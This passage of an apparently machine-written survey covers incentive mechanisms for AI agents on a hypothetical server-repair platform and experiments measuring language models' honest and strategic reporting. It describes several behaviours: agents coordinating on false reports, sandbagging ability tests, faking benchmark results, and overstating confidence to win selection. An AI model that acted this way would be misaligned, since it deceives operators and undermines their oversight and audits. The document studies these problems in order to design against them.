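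An agent that expects the other to be honest does best by being honest too. But if the schedule that applies after a reported change pays more, both agents can gain by falsely reporting a change. Han and Leal prove that honest reporting can support a wide range of outcomes, some of them bad for the public. For example, competing sellers can keep prices at the monopoly level if each promises to cut its price as soon as buyers honestly report that a competitor has done so.

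Han and Leal tested these rules in a laboratory, with people as the two principals and two agents. Both agents told the truth in 67.3% of report pairs, and 29.4% of agents never lied. As the agents gained experience, they disagreed less often, but the predicted probability of a joint false report rose from about 9% at the start to just under 20% at the end, and in many groups it reached nearly 40%. Groups whose agents coordinated on a lie at least once earned about 8% less than groups that never did, because attempts to coordinate often failed and left both agents with nothing. Agents from a single developer would coordinate more easily, so the zero payment for disagreement would deter them less.

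## Theory: what occasional or partial checking adds

Peer prediction compares agents' reports only with one another, so agents that coordinate can defeat it. An operator that checks even a few reports against ground truth has a standard that the agents don't control.

### How large a penalty must be

Suppose a lie gains B's developer $10, and the operator audits a random 5% of reports and fines the developer for each false one it finds. A lie then costs the developer 5% of the fine on average, so the fine must exceed $10 ÷ 0.05 = $200 to deter lying. If the operator audits only 1% of reports, the fine must exceed $1,000. When the developers are rivals, the gain also includes any benefit from a competitor's loss. If B's lie also costs A $50, and B's developer values each dollar A loses at 50 cents, the lie is worth $35, and the fine must exceed $700 at the 5% audit rate.

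By this arithmetic, an operator could check very few reports if it threatened large enough fines. But Gans and Holden (2026) show in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* that rare audits can deter every type of agent only if the evidence of a violation survives. On the repair platform, the operator would at least have to store the disks that agents remove.

Several things limit fines between firms. A developer can't pay more than it owns, and it may refuse to join a platform where one week's fines could ruin it. Courts in common-law countries may also decline to enforce a contractual penalty that is out of all proportion to the interest it protects.

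Honest mistakes raise the necessary fine further. Suppose half of all servers are faulty and an inspection is right 80% of the time. If B sees no fault but reports one, an audit will find the report false 80% of the time, compared with 20% if B reports honestly. Lying adds only 60 percentage points to the chance that an audit leads to a fine, so the fine must exceed $333 instead of $200. Honest agents then lose an average of $3.33 per report, which the operator has to make up in fees if it wants them to stay.

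An operator that cannot fine agents can still deny the job to those it catches lying. *Information Design in Allocation with Costly Verification* (2022) describes such rules, which set how likely the operator is to check each report and how likely the agent is to receive the good, in this case the job. Suppose an honest agent wins a job half the time and makes $10 on it, while a lying agent wins every time unless the operator catches it. The honest agent earns $5 on average, so the operator must check at least half of the reports to keep the lying agent from earning more.

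### Scoring a stated probability

A fine for lying doesn't suit a statement of confidence, because no single outcome can prove such a statement false. A proper scoring rule instead pays the agent for each stated probability according to what happened, so no one has to decide whether the agent lied.

The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, is a common example. If r is the stated probability and y is 1 for success and 0 for failure, one version of the score is

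S(r, y) = 1 − (r − y)²

C believes its chance is 60%. If it says so, it scores 0.84 when the repair works and 0.64 when it fails, an average of 0.76. If it says 95%, it scores 0.9975 or 0.0975, an average of about 0.64. For any true belief q, the expected score is

1 − q(1 − q) − (r − q)²

Only the last term depends on the report, and it is zero when r equals q. C loses 0.35² ≈ 0.12 if it exaggerates by 35 points, but only 0.01 if it exaggerates by 10.

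### When confidence decides who is selected

The proof that honesty is best assumes that the score is all the agent receives. On the repair platform, the operator also uses stated confidence to choose who gets the job. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, show what goes wrong. Suppose an agent would lose the selection by reporting its true belief but win it by adding d, and that winning is worth b. If η is the weight of the score in the agent's payoff, the lie pays whenever

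b > ηd²

With a weight of 1 and an overstatement of 0.1, any benefit above 0.01 is enough.

An agent gains the whole benefit as soon as its report passes its rival's, but a small overstatement costs it almost nothing. Suppose the weight is $100 and the job brings a profit of $30. If B reports 80% and C believes its own chance is 79%, C can win the job by reporting 81%, which loses it 4 cents on its score. The operator would have to raise the weight above $75,000 to prevent this. Closer contests would require even larger weights, so no finite weight keeps agents honest in every contest.

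### Audited Pivot Scoring, term by term

In October 2026, Zhou and colleagues proposed the Audited Pivot Scoring Mechanism (APSM) to solve this problem. Suppose agents A, B and C each diagnose a broken server and state how likely their diagnosis is to be right. A believes its diagnosis is 50% likely to be right, B 80% and C 60%. The operator acts on the diagnosis with the highest stated probability and gains $100 if it is right. The operator also gives the chosen agent follow-up work that brings the agent a $30 profit.

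The mechanism's transfer to agent i is

Tᵢ = −Gᵢ − pᵢ + (zᵢ/ε)[xᵢyᵢ + ηS(rᵢ, yᵢ)]

Gᵢ is the benefit of being chosen. B makes $30 on the follow-up work and the operator deducts $30, so being chosen no longer benefits B in itself.

The pivot charge pᵢ is what agent i's presence costs the others, according to their reports. Without B, the operator would have acted on C's diagnosis, whose reported value is 60% of $100, so B pays $60. A and C pay nothing, because the operator would choose B with or without them.

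The amount xᵢyᵢ is $100 if the operator acts on agent i's diagnosis and it proves right, and zero otherwise. B expects to receive $80 and pays $60, so it expects to gain $20. C could win only by reporting more than 80%. It would then pay $80 for a diagnosis it expects to bring $60, so it would expect to lose $20. As under VCG, an agent that causes a worse outcome by lying bears the loss itself.

To pay these amounts, the operator needs to know whether the diagnosis was right. It audits each diagnosis with probability ε, and zᵢ is 1 if it audits agent i's diagnosis and 0 if it doesn't. Dividing the payment by ε makes up for the diagnoses that aren't audited. If the operator audits 10% of diagnoses, B receives $1,000 for a correct one that is audited and nothing without an audit, so it still expects $80. The chance of an audit must not depend on the reports, and the operator must also audit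 diagnoses it didn't act on. It can check a diagnosis it didn't use, but if B repairs a server, nobody can find out whether C would have managed to repair it.

Without the Brier score, B could report anything above 60%, since every such report leads to the same choice and the same charge. With a score weight η of $20, B does best by reporting exactly 80%, though reporting 95% would cost it only 45 cents.

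If Hᵢ is the highest reported value the others could reach without agent i, the expected payoff is

xᵢqᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ xⱼrⱼ − Hᵢ + ηS̄(rᵢ; qᵢ)

where S̄ is the expected score. For B this comes to $80 + $0 − $60 + $16.80 = $36.80. The first three terms have the same form as an agent's payoff under VCG, so an honest report maximises them, and it also maximises the score. Zhou and colleagues conclude that honesty is the unique best report whatever the other agents say, and that any other report costs the agent at least η(r − q)² on average. They assume that agents settle on their diagnoses before reporting, care only about average payoffs in the current round, and receive no benefit from selection that the operator has failed to deduct.

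Boutilier showed in 2011 that the compensation and the score would be enough by themselves under these assumptions. The other terms matter when agents calculate imperfectly. If C believes 79% but reports 81% to overtake B, the simpler scheme costs it less than a cent, which a model could easily overlook. APSM costs it a further dollar, because C pays $80 for a diagnosis it expects to bring $79. But neither scheme was better on every measure in tests on language models.

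The pivot charge also brings back a problem from the second-price auction, which is that one agent can raise what a rival pays. If C reports 79% instead of 60%, it loses 72 cents in score and raises B's charge by $19. C's developer gains from this if it values each dollar B loses at 4 cents or more. An operator dealing with hostile rivals may prefer the simpler scheme, under which C's report does not affect B's payoff. If one developer owned both B and C, it could have C report 50%, which would save $10 on B's charge and lose 20 cents in C's score. Zhou and colleagues do not address collusion.

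### Rare audits and unknown benefits

Reweighting keeps the average payment the same but makes individual payments more erratic. If F is the amount in square brackets, the variance of the audited payment is

E[F²]/ε − (E[F])²

so it grows roughly in proportion to 1/ε as audits become rarer. In the example, the standard deviation of B's payoff is $45 if the operator audits everything, $323 if it audits 10% and $1,062 if it audits 1%. At 10%, B loses $60 in nine rounds out of ten and usually makes more than $1,100 in the other. The theorem covers an agent that cares only about the average, but a small repair firm might run out of money first.

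Benefits the operator doesn't know about are more damaging. Suppose selection also lets C's developer see customer data worth $5 to it, and the operator is unaware of this. C believes 78% and B reports 80%. By reporting slightly more than 80%, C loses $2 on the diagnosis and about a cent on the score, and gains $5. C will lie whenever it is within about 5 points of the leader. Under the simpler scheme it would lie whenever it was within 50 points, so the pivot terms confine the damage to close contests. Zhou and colleagues prove that no finite score weight removes all of this damage. If the operator deducts too much, agents instead have a reason to understate their confidence to avoid selection.

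Rival developers can benefit from winning in many ways that the operator cannot see or put a price on, such as publicity, data, or keeping a competitor out. Exact compensation is most plausible where the operator itself creates the main benefit, such as a fixed amount of follow-up work.

### Spot checks compared with peer prediction

An operator that can check only some reports could pay for the rest according to peer-prediction scores or pay a fixed amount for each. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, find that the fixed payment often requires fewer checks than peer prediction. Agents in their model can either work to obtain useful information or use something everyone can see without effort, such as an essay's length or a server's serial number.

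Suppose half of all servers are faulty, an inspection costs an agent $10, and its result is right 80% of the time. For each report it checks, the operator pays the agent $100 if the report matches the server's true state. It also deducts $100 if the agent's report on another server matches the true state of an unrelated server. Before the cost of inspecting, an honest agent earns an average of $30 per check, while an agent that reports by serial number earns nothing on average. If the operator pays a fixed amount for unchecked reports, inspecting is worthwhile for the agent once the operator checks more than a third of reports. This holds whatever the other agents do, so honesty is a dominant strategy.

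Now suppose the operator scores unchecked reports by the agreement rule described earlier, also at $100 a point. Two honest agents earn $18 each per unchecked report, but two that share the serial-number code earn $50. If p is the share of reports checked, honesty pays the pair better only if

30p + 18(1 − p) − 10 > 50(1 − p)

which requires p to exceed 68%. The operator could instead try to make each agent abandon the code while the other still uses it, but that would take checks on more than 75% of reports.

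Gao and colleagues prove that plain checks never need a higher checking rate than checks combined with peer prediction, provided the peer-prediction rule meets two conditions. When there are no checks and no inspection costs, reporting the free signal must be an equilibrium, and it must pay agents more than honest reporting does. They show that both conditions hold for every peer-prediction rule they know of that works without advance knowledge of how agents' observations are distributed.

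The comparison requires honesty to be the best-paid equilibrium. If the operator only needs honesty to be an equilibrium, the agreement rule requires no checks in this example. Two honest agents each make $8 after the cost of inspecting, and an agent that switched to serial numbers while the other stayed honest would make nothing. An operator might rely on this weaker requirement if the agents had no way to settle on a code.

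Plain checks also protect rivals from one another, because each agent's payment depends only on its own reports and the truth. One agent cannot lower another's score, and a developer gains nothing by having two agents use the same code.

Gao and colleagues assume that rewards cost the operator nothing, as with grades or points. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Spot Check Equivalence*, ask how much money an operator must pay to get a given level of effort when payments cannot fall below zero. They rate each peer-prediction rule by the share of tasks an operator would have to check to motivate agents equally well. In a simulation with 50 agents and 500 tasks, simple agreement scoring did better than checking 60% of tasks, and three more elaborate rules did nearly as well as checking 50%. The simulated agents always reported what they saw and chose only how hard to work, so the results support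 using peer prediction to discourage laziness but don't show whether it prevents lying or coordinated codes.

### When some false reports are impossible

Operators can sometimes rule out particular lies without checking everything. Green and Laffont (1986) studied partial verification, in which each participant can make some false reports but not others. Suppose the operator notices when an agent overstates its completed repairs by more than 10. Three agents have completed 80, 90 and 100 repairs, and the operator wants to admit those with at least 90.

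If the operator admits anyone who reports 90, the agent with 80 gets in by overstating its record. If it requires 100, the agent with 90 can overstate its record enough to get in, but the agent with 80 cannot. The operator then admits exactly the agents it wants, although one of them lied. The revelation principle fails here because, without payments, no rule with honest reporting can achieve the same result. Such a rule would have to admit an agent that reports 90, and the agent with 80 could report the same.

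*Project selection with partially verifiable information* (2020) credits Green and Laffont with identifying exactly when the principle holds. Their Nested Range Condition requires that if one agent can pass for a second, and the second for a third, the first can also pass for the third. The condition fails here because the agent with 80 repairs can pass for one with 90, and an agent with 90 for one with 100, but the agent with 80 cannot pass for one with 100. *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification* (2021) proves that when the principle fails, finding the best rule is NP-hard even with only two possible outcomes, meaning that no known method can do it efficiently in every case.

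The condition holds if agents can hide evidence but not fabricate it, as with tamper-proof repair logs. Such evidence can sometimes replace payments. *Partial Verification as a Substitute for Money* (2018) gives a general method for determining what a designer must assume to use it this way.

### Abilities that agents can hide but not fake

Bergemann and colleagues apply the same idea to tests of ability. An agent that can do difficult repairs can fail a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, but an agent that can't do them cannot pass. The operator commits in advance to how much freedom an agent gets for each score, so a capable agent will hide its ability if a low score earns it more freedom.

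Their model resembles the earlier budget example, in which the operator wants a budget equal to the fault's severity θ and the agent wants θ + b. If the agent's bias b is known, the best ceiling is 1 − b. A ceiling of a binds when the severity is above a − b, and the average severity in those cases is (1 + a − b)/2. The best ceiling equals this average, which gives a = 1 − b.

Now suppose the operator faces two equally common types of agent. The weaker can carry out repairs with budgets up to 0.9, and the stronger can handle any repair. The best ceilings depend on which of them is more biased:

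| | Weaker agent | Stronger agent |
|---|---|---|
| Bias falls with ability | bias 0.3, ceiling 0.7 | bias 0.1, ceiling 0.9 |
| Bias rises with ability | bias 0.1, ceiling 0.9 | bias 0.3, ceiling 0.7 |

If more able agents are less biased, the test lets the operator do as well as if it had known each agent's ability and bias from the start. The stronger agent passes because passing earns it the higher ceiling. The weaker agent would like that ceiling too, but it can't pass.

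If bias rises with ability, the stronger agent fails on purpose to get the ceiling of 0.9. The operator can prevent this only by making the ceiling for a pass at least as high as the ceiling for a failure. It then does best by giving both agents a ceiling of about 0.78, which it could have set without any test. The operator's average squared error is then about 0.033, compared with 0.031 if it could tell the agents apart.

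Bergemann and colleagues prove both results for a continuous range of abilities, assuming that permissions are ceilings. When bias rises and then falls with ability, the best rule may give one ceiling to a middle group and a higher one to the most capable agents, whose scores show that they are less biased.

The operator can't tell which case it is in without knowing how bias varies with ability. On a shared platform, that relationship may depend more on the developers' businesses than on their models. If the developers of the strongest agents also sell replacement parts, for example, those agents may favour the largest budgets. Even a perfect test of ability doesn't show whether an agent will use that ability on the job. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) proves a revelation principle for AI agents under partial verification, but notes that the principle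 concerns private information and does not make hidden actions observable.

### Whether benchmark results can be faked

An agent can pass a test without having the ability the test is meant to measure. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* reports that models have exploited evaluations with imperfect supervision and produced deceptive results. Gans and Holden describe cybersecurity evaluations at OpenAI in July 2026 in which many agents had obtained the required answers by unauthorised means. Developers can also train an agent on the test questions or submit a stronger model for testing than the one they deploy.

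Faking removes the benefit of the test even when bias falls with ability. If the weaker agent can fake a pass, it will also claim the ceiling of 0.9. The operator can then no longer treat the two agents differently, and its best choice is again about 0.78 for both. If agents can exaggerate only by a limited amount, the operator may be able to raise the pass mark, as it did with the repair records, but it can't take scores at face value.

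The assumption is more plausible when the operator writes new tasks, runs the test itself on the version of the agent that will do the work, and grades the result by whether the server runs. A published score from the developer has none of these safeguards. Even a well-protected test gives only a lower bound on ability, because a capable agent can still fail it on purpose.

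## Experiments: how language-model agents report in auctions, matching and selection

The proofs so far describe agents that find and submit their best report. A language model may instead misreport under a rule that makes honesty its best choice, or report honestly under a rule that rewards lying. Researchers can measure both departures when they know the model's private information.

### Auctions in which honesty is best

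Albayaydh and Zhao ran one of the simplest tests of this kind in August 2026. Three agents bid for an item they valued at, for example, 40, 65 and 90. The highest bidder won and paid the second-highest bid, so honesty was a dominant strategy, as it is in the second-price repair auction. They ran 30 trials with each of two models from Meta, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 4 Scout. The agent with the highest value won every trial. The winning agent bid its exact value in all 30 trials with Llama 4 Scout, but in only one with Llama 3.1 8B.

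Albayaydh and Zhao conclude that a mechanism's guarantee of honesty doesn't automatically hold for language models and depends on which model is bidding. But the 3.3% makes Llama 3.1 8B look more dishonest than it was. Its winning bids ranged from 75 to 100 and averaged less than one point below its value of 90. If its rivals bid honestly, any bid above 65 won the item at a price of 65, so these errors didn't affect its profit. They look more like imprecision than an attempt to profit. They would matter against rivals whose values were closer to its own, since an agent that bids 75 loses a profitable item to one that bids 80.

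The test has other limits. Both models are small by 2026 standards and come from the same developer. The winner's true value seems to have been 90 in every trial, so the 30 trials are close to repeats of a single case. Albayaydh and Zhao also disclose that a parsing error made Llama 4 Scout look less truthful in their first run. Their program took the first number in each answer as the bid, even when that number only labelled a step in the model's reasoning. They corrected the program and reran the trials. They kept no transcripts of the auctions, so nobody can check why Llama 3.1 8B so rarely bid its exact value.

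A larger comparison separates the rules more clearly. Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, which they revised in September 2026, tested five models in seven auction formats. Each auction had three bidders running the same model, and the prompt told every bidder that its top priority was to maximise its expected profit. Shah and colleagues measured the average distance between the actual bid and the theoretically best one, as a percentage of the average best bid. The table gives this error for auctions in which each bidder knows its own value and the values are independent:

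| Bidder | Winner pays second-highest bid | Winner pays own bid |
|---|---|---|
| People | 5.6% | 24.8% |
| GPT-4o | 8.7% | 27.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 9.7% | 24.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.0% | 27.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 54.9% | 38.2% |

The figures for people are approximate because Shah and colleagues reconstructed them from averages in published experiments. The models' figures in the second-price column are based on 270 bids by GPT-4o and 87 to 90 by each of the other models.

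When winners pay their own bids, a bidder with two rivals should bid two thirds of its value in equilibrium. Bidding below value, or shading, corresponds to the agents' padding in the earlier repair auction. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash usually bid more than two thirds of their values, so they shaded too little. Under the second-price rule, they should have bid their true values, but most of GPT-4o's errors and all of Gemini's were bids below value.

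People err in the other direction under the second-price rule. In the laboratory study that Shah and colleagues use for comparison, 67% of human bids were above the bidder's value and 6% were below it. In a repair auction, people would tend to report less than their costs, while GPT-4o would report more. An operator that tested its rule on people would therefore misjudge what it would pay agents.

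GPT-5-mini, which reasons at length before it answers, made almost no errors in these two formats. It did worse when the item had the same value for everyone and each bidder had only a rough estimate of it. The highest bidder then tends to be the one that overestimated most, so a bidder should allow for the likelihood that its estimate is too high if it wins. GPT-5-mini's bids were off by 15% under the second-price rule and by 30% when winners paid their own bids. Repair agents face the same problem if nobody knows what is wrong with a server and the most optimistic estimate wins the job.

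Clearer rules also helped. Shah and colleagues ran an auction in which the price rises until one bidder remains, the counterpart of a repair auction in which the price falls. GPT-4o's error was 0.8%, compared with 10.7% for sealed second-price bids on similar items. GPT-5-mini stated the right strategy but never completed the step-by-step procedure, so it produced no bids to measure. Another test kept the sealed auction's rules and payoffs and changed only the description, telling bidders to think of their bid as the price at which they would drop out of a rising auction. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku then bid more truthfully. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which already bid close to its value, did not improve.

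### Matching without payments

Some platforms assign work by rankings instead of price. Suppose five repair agents each want one of five customers. Each agent ranks the customers, and each customer ranks the agents. Whether an agent should rank honestly depends on when a customer's acceptance becomes final.

Under the Boston mechanism, once used to assign school places in that city, each acceptance is final immediately. Suppose A's favorite customer is X and its second choice is Y. B also ranks X first, and X prefers B to A. C ranks Y first. If A ranks honestly, X takes B, Y takes C, and A gets a customer it likes less. If Y prefers A to C, A can get Y by falsely ranking it first.

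Under deferred acceptance, customers accept applicants only provisionally. When X turns A down, A applies to Y, and Y drops C for A. A has lost nothing by trying X first. Ranking customers honestly is a dominant strategy for every agent that applies.

In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) tested these two rules and three others. In random serial dictatorship, agents choose in an order drawn by lot. In top trading cycles, each agent points to its favourite customer and each customer to its favourite agent. Whenever the pointing forms a loop, every agent in the loop gets the customer it points to. Honesty is a dominant strategy for the agents under both of these rules. Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance begins like the ordinary version, then cancels provisional acceptances that displaced another agent but did not last. An agent can sometimes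 gain by lying under this rule, though it is hard to work out how.

The agents ran on GPT-5.2, with its extended reasoning switched off, or Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each market had five agents on each side, all running the same model. Five sets of preferences, three descriptions of the market and 100 trials of each combination gave 15,000 rankings per rule across the two models. Every agent knew everyone's preferences, which made profitable lies as easy to find as possible. A ranking counted as truthful only if it matched the agent's true ranking exactly.

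| Rule | Is honesty always best? | Truthful models | Truthful people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random serial dictatorship | Yes | 99–100% | 40–60% |
| Deferred acceptance | Yes | 95% | about 55% |
| Top trading cycles | Yes | mostly 70–90% for Gemini, higher for GPT-5.2 | 56–96% |
| Efficiency-adjusted | No | 87% | about 70% |
| Boston | No | lowest of the five | widespread misreporting |

The figures for the two versions of deferred acceptance come from two sets of preferences that Cerrone, Hermstrüwer and Kesten also used in an earlier experiment with people. Hoshino and colleagues reused that experiment's instructions for these two rules, so this is the fairest comparison of models with people. For the other rules, models and people received different instructions.

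The models were more honest than people under both versions of deferred acceptance. They were more honest under the ordinary rule, which never rewards lying, than under the efficiency-adjusted rule, which can. People were more honest under the efficiency-adjusted rule. Hoshino and colleagues take this as a sign that models follow the theory more closely than people do.

Top trading cycles does not fit this pattern. Honesty is always the best strategy under it, yet Gemini 2.5 Flash was less truthful there than under the efficiency-adjusted rule. GPT-5.2 was more truthful under top trading cycles. Hoshino and colleagues suggest that the models may not have fully understood the more complicated procedures, or may have reasoned too cleverly about them. The models were almost perfectly honest under the simplest rule, where agents pick in turn.

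The effects of misreporting support this explanation. Under the Boston mechanism, agents that misreported often got a better partner than they would have if everyone had been honest. Under the efficiency-adjusted rule, misreporting rarely helped the agent and often hurt it, even with preferences that made a profitable lie possible. With three of the five sets of preferences, no profitable lie existed, but the models still misreported more often than under ordinary deferred acceptance.

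GPT-5.2 also became less truthful under three of the rules when Hoshino and colleagues described the applicants as job seekers instead of students or parents. Each prompt fixed the same preferences, and the procedure did not change, so only the reports differed. This is a different problem from the one Guo raises, who argues that VCG fails when the preferences themselves depend on the prompt.

Some agents named the mechanism and its dominant strategy in their reasoning although the prompt mentioned neither, presumably because their training data covered these rules. This prior knowledge may partly explain why honesty was high under deferred acceptance, and a platform that invents its own rule can't count on agents having it. Hoshino and colleagues recommend publishing explanations of a mechanism so that future models can learn how to behave under it.

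### Selection by stated confidence

Honesty was the best policy under most of the rules above. In October 2026, Zhou and colleagues reported how models behave when a platform chooses agents by their stated confidence, which gives the agents a reason to exaggerate. Their test also mixed models from two developers, Alibaba (Qwen) and DeepSeek. It used six agents, two each running Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. For each of 200 web searches, every agent found material and stated how likely it was to be relevant, and the platform used the two agents with the highest stated confidence.

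Zhou and colleagues held each agent's material and first stated confidence fixed, then asked the same model for a final figure under one of three conditions. In the neutral condition, they asked again without adding an incentive. In the selection condition, the agent gained if the platform chose it. In the third condition, the agent also received a Brier score, which on its own makes honest reporting the best strategy. They collected 1,200 reports per condition.

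| Condition | Rise in confidence over neutral | Low-confidence agents that crossed the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | – | 0% |
| Selection | 0.218 | 95.8% |
| Selection and score | 0.070 | 51.6% |

The last column covers agents whose first reported confidence was too low for selection. When only selection mattered, nearly all of them raised their reports enough to cross the cutoff. The payoffs explain the increase, since the material was the same and no agent crossed when Zhou and colleagues only asked again. But the first report was an unstable measure of what a model believed. In the neutral condition, the new report differed from it by 0.185 on average.

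The score reduced exaggeration, but it was too small to make honesty the best strategy. According to the parameters that Zhou and colleagues give, selection was worth 1 point, and even the worst possible exaggeration lowered an agent's expected score by less than 1 point. Every agent below the cutoff therefore stood to gain by crossing it, as long as the others were honest. The 51.6% means that about half of the agents took an opportunity to gain by lying.

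### What the calculator changes

Zhou and colleagues then gave the models a tool that listed the expected payoff of each report they could make. Every agent consulted the tool, which did not mark the best report, and still chose for itself what to submit. The researchers compared the plain score with two schemes that deduct the benefit of being selected: the simpler compensated scheme and Audited Pivot Scoring, which is derived with the rules for partial checking.

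| Rule, with calculator | Crossed the cutoff | Chose the best-paid report | Platform's choice matched honest reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain score | 75.3% | 78.3% | 0% |
| Simpler compensated scheme | 2.1% | 93.7% | 92.5% |
| Audited Pivot Scoring | 0.8% | 86.7% | 85.5% |

The fall from 75.3% to 2.1% and 0.8% shows that the models responded to payoffs they could read, but not that they understood the rules. Under the compensated schemes, a model's own belief had the highest payoff in the list, so it could report honestly just by picking the largest number. Zhou and colleagues did not report a test of these schemes without the calculator, so their results don't show whether a model given only a description of the rule would report honestly.

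Under the plain score, where lying was profitable, agents with the calculator crossed the cutoff 75.3% of the time and agents without it 51.6%. These figures come from two separate experiments, and the agents with the calculator also saw their competitors' reports, so the calculator may not explain the whole difference. Still, some of the honesty in the earlier experiment probably came from agents that had not worked out how much they could gain by lying. Giving agents a calculator helps an operator only when the operator's rule already makes honesty the most profitable choice.

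On the repair platform, somebody would have to supply this tool, which requires the agent's private belief and an assumption about what the other agents will report. B's developer would not want to reveal B's belief to a tool run by the operator. If the developer built its own tool, it could include its gains from A's losses in the calculation, and the tool might then show that lying is the better choice.

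Any error in the operator's estimate of what selection is worth also carries over into the tool's results. Zhou and colleagues tested this in a simulation in which a program, not a language model, chose each report. When the estimate was correct, both Audited Pivot Scoring and the simpler scheme always produced the same selection as honest reports. When it was off by 5%, Audited Pivot Scoring did so in 46.5% of cases and the simpler scheme in about 15%.

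They used another simulation to estimate how much exaggeration harms the operator. Six specialist agents diagnosed 50 database faults, and the platform forwarded two diagnoses for each fault. When the program chose the most profitable reports, the selected pair succeeded by the benchmark's standard in 62.7% of cases under the plain score and 90.7% under Audited Pivot Scoring.

A further simulation shows how mixing agents from different developers can put an honest one at a disadvantage. DeepSeek's stated confidence was much more accurate than Qwen's, but to maximise its payoff under the plain score, it would have had to change its reports by about 0.67 on average, against 0.20 for the Qwen models. Zhou and colleagues warn against concluding that DeepSeek is more strategic, because the figure depends on how far an agent starts from the cutoff. Qwen's overconfident reports probably set a high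 cutoff, which a more accurate agent could reach only by exaggerating a great deal. On the repair platform, C could similarly take work from B through overconfidence, without intending to deceive anyone.

### Strategy, misunderstanding and habit

A false report alone does not show why a model made it. A strategic one should earn the agent more, and the model should stop making it when the payoff disappears. The selection experiment provides the best evidence of strategic misreporting, because reported confidence rose when selection became valuable and fell when the score penalized exaggeration. The profitable lies under the Boston mechanism also fit this pattern. Better information does not remove the motive. In one of Zhou and colleagues' simulations, discussion among the agents made their beliefs much more accurate, but the most profitable reports under the plain score still differed from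 those beliefs by 0.22 on average.

A model may also misreport because it misunderstands the rule, even though it has nothing to gain. GPT-4o bid too low under the second-price rule, which could only make it miss items it would have profited from winning. Its bids became more truthful when Shah and colleagues changed the description of the rule but not the payoffs. A model that was lying strategically would have had no reason to change its bids. Misunderstanding probably also explains the unprofitable lies under efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance, although Hoshino and colleagues could not rule out that the models were reasoning too cleverly.

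Training can also give a model a habit that it follows whatever the rule, and bargaining may be an example. Albayaydh and Zhao had pairs of agents divide two goods, each worth twice as much to one agent as to the other. Giving each good to the agent that valued it more would have produced a total value of 400, while splitting both equally produced 300, or 75% of the maximum. Agents that negotiated freely and reached a deal averaged 75–76%. Albayaydh and Zhao suggest that training models to be agreeable may lead them to concede too soon, but they did not test this, and the agents may have failed to notice the better trade.

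Habit can also make a model report honestly. In the selection experiment, some of the agents that did not exaggerate when it would have benefited them may have been trained to state their confidence accurately. Others may have failed to see the benefit, and the reports would look the same in either case. The effect of the job-market description is also ambiguous, because the model may associate job applications with strategic behaviour or may just have interpreted that version of the instructions differently.

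To separate these causes, an experimenter would have to vary the payoffs and the wording one at a time. Each study did part of this. Zhou and colleagues changed the payoffs, Shah and colleagues changed the description, and Hoshino and colleagues changed both the rule and the setting. Running the same model with and without a calculator under every rule would help show how many of its errors come from miscalculation.

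An operator needs to know why an agent misreports, because each cause calls for a different response. Changing the payments can discourage strategic lies. Larger payments do little for an agent that misunderstands the rule, but a simpler procedure or a clearer description may help. A trained habit is mostly up to the developer to fix. If B pads its costs out of habit under a second-price rule, its developer loses some profitable jobs and has a reason to retrain it. The operator can only wait for that or exclude B.

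### What prompted payoffs reveal about agents trained for profit

In all four studies, the prompt only described the payoff. The model received no money, and a poor report did not change its parameters. The experiments therefore measure whether a model can work out which report serves a stated goal and whether it then submits that report. A developer that trained its agent on profits from the repair platform would instead reinforce whichever reports had earned the most.

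Training agents on profit would probably make them less honest than they were in the experiments where lying is profitable. About half of the agents below the cutoff passed up an easy gain under the plain score, and this training would push them to take it. A developer could also train away a general habit of honesty if that habit cost money. Current models can already find profitable lies when the rules are simple and they know the other agents' preferences, so a developer would not have to teach this ability from scratch.

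Where honest reporting is most profitable, training for profit should in principle reduce misreporting, but the incentive may be weak. In the earlier example of competing developers, an agent that always reported 10% less than its cost lost 17 cents per job, or about 1% of the average profit of $16.67. Training could easily fail to detect such a small loss among the much larger random differences between jobs. Shah and colleagues also showed models the results of earlier auctions, without changing the models' parameters, and found no meaningful learning.

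The experiments do not show how agents behave when their developers are rivals. Each agent's stated payoff depended on its own result and not on how much a competitor lost, so the experiments did not test spiteful bidding, which undermines the second-price rule's incentive to bid honestly. Zhou and colleagues combined models from Alibaba and DeepSeek, but the researchers set the payoffs, and neither company stood to gain from the outcome. Albayaydh and Zhao call pairings of different models the realistic case for agents that communicate over A2A, but they report results for only one model at a time.

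None of the four studies used the strongest models available in autumn 2026. If GPT-5-mini is typical of models that reason at length, such models misunderstand simple auctions less often. This would make them more honest under a second-price rule, but it could also make them better at finding profitable lies under a rule like the plain score. An operator therefore can't assume that a result from a small model will hold for a larger one. Albayaydh and Zhao warn that replacing the model behind an agent could change how it responds to incentives without any sign at the protocol level. On the repair platform, B's developer could replace the model overnight, and the operator would have to test B again to learn whether it still reports its costs honestly.

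## Experiments: scoring language models' answers against one another

In the auction and selection experiments, the researchers knew each model's private information, so they could tell when it misreported. But an operator that asks agents why a server failed can often only compare their answers with one another. Economists designed peer prediction for this situation, and two groups of researchers have now applied it to text written by language models.

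### How one answer helps to predict another

In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen give models three roles. The source is the model whose answer is being scored. The target is another model that answered the same question. The expert, often a much smaller model, tries to predict the target's answer, once with the source's answer in front of it and once without. The source's score is

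log Pr(target's answer | source's answer) − log Pr(target's answer)

where both probabilities come from the expert.

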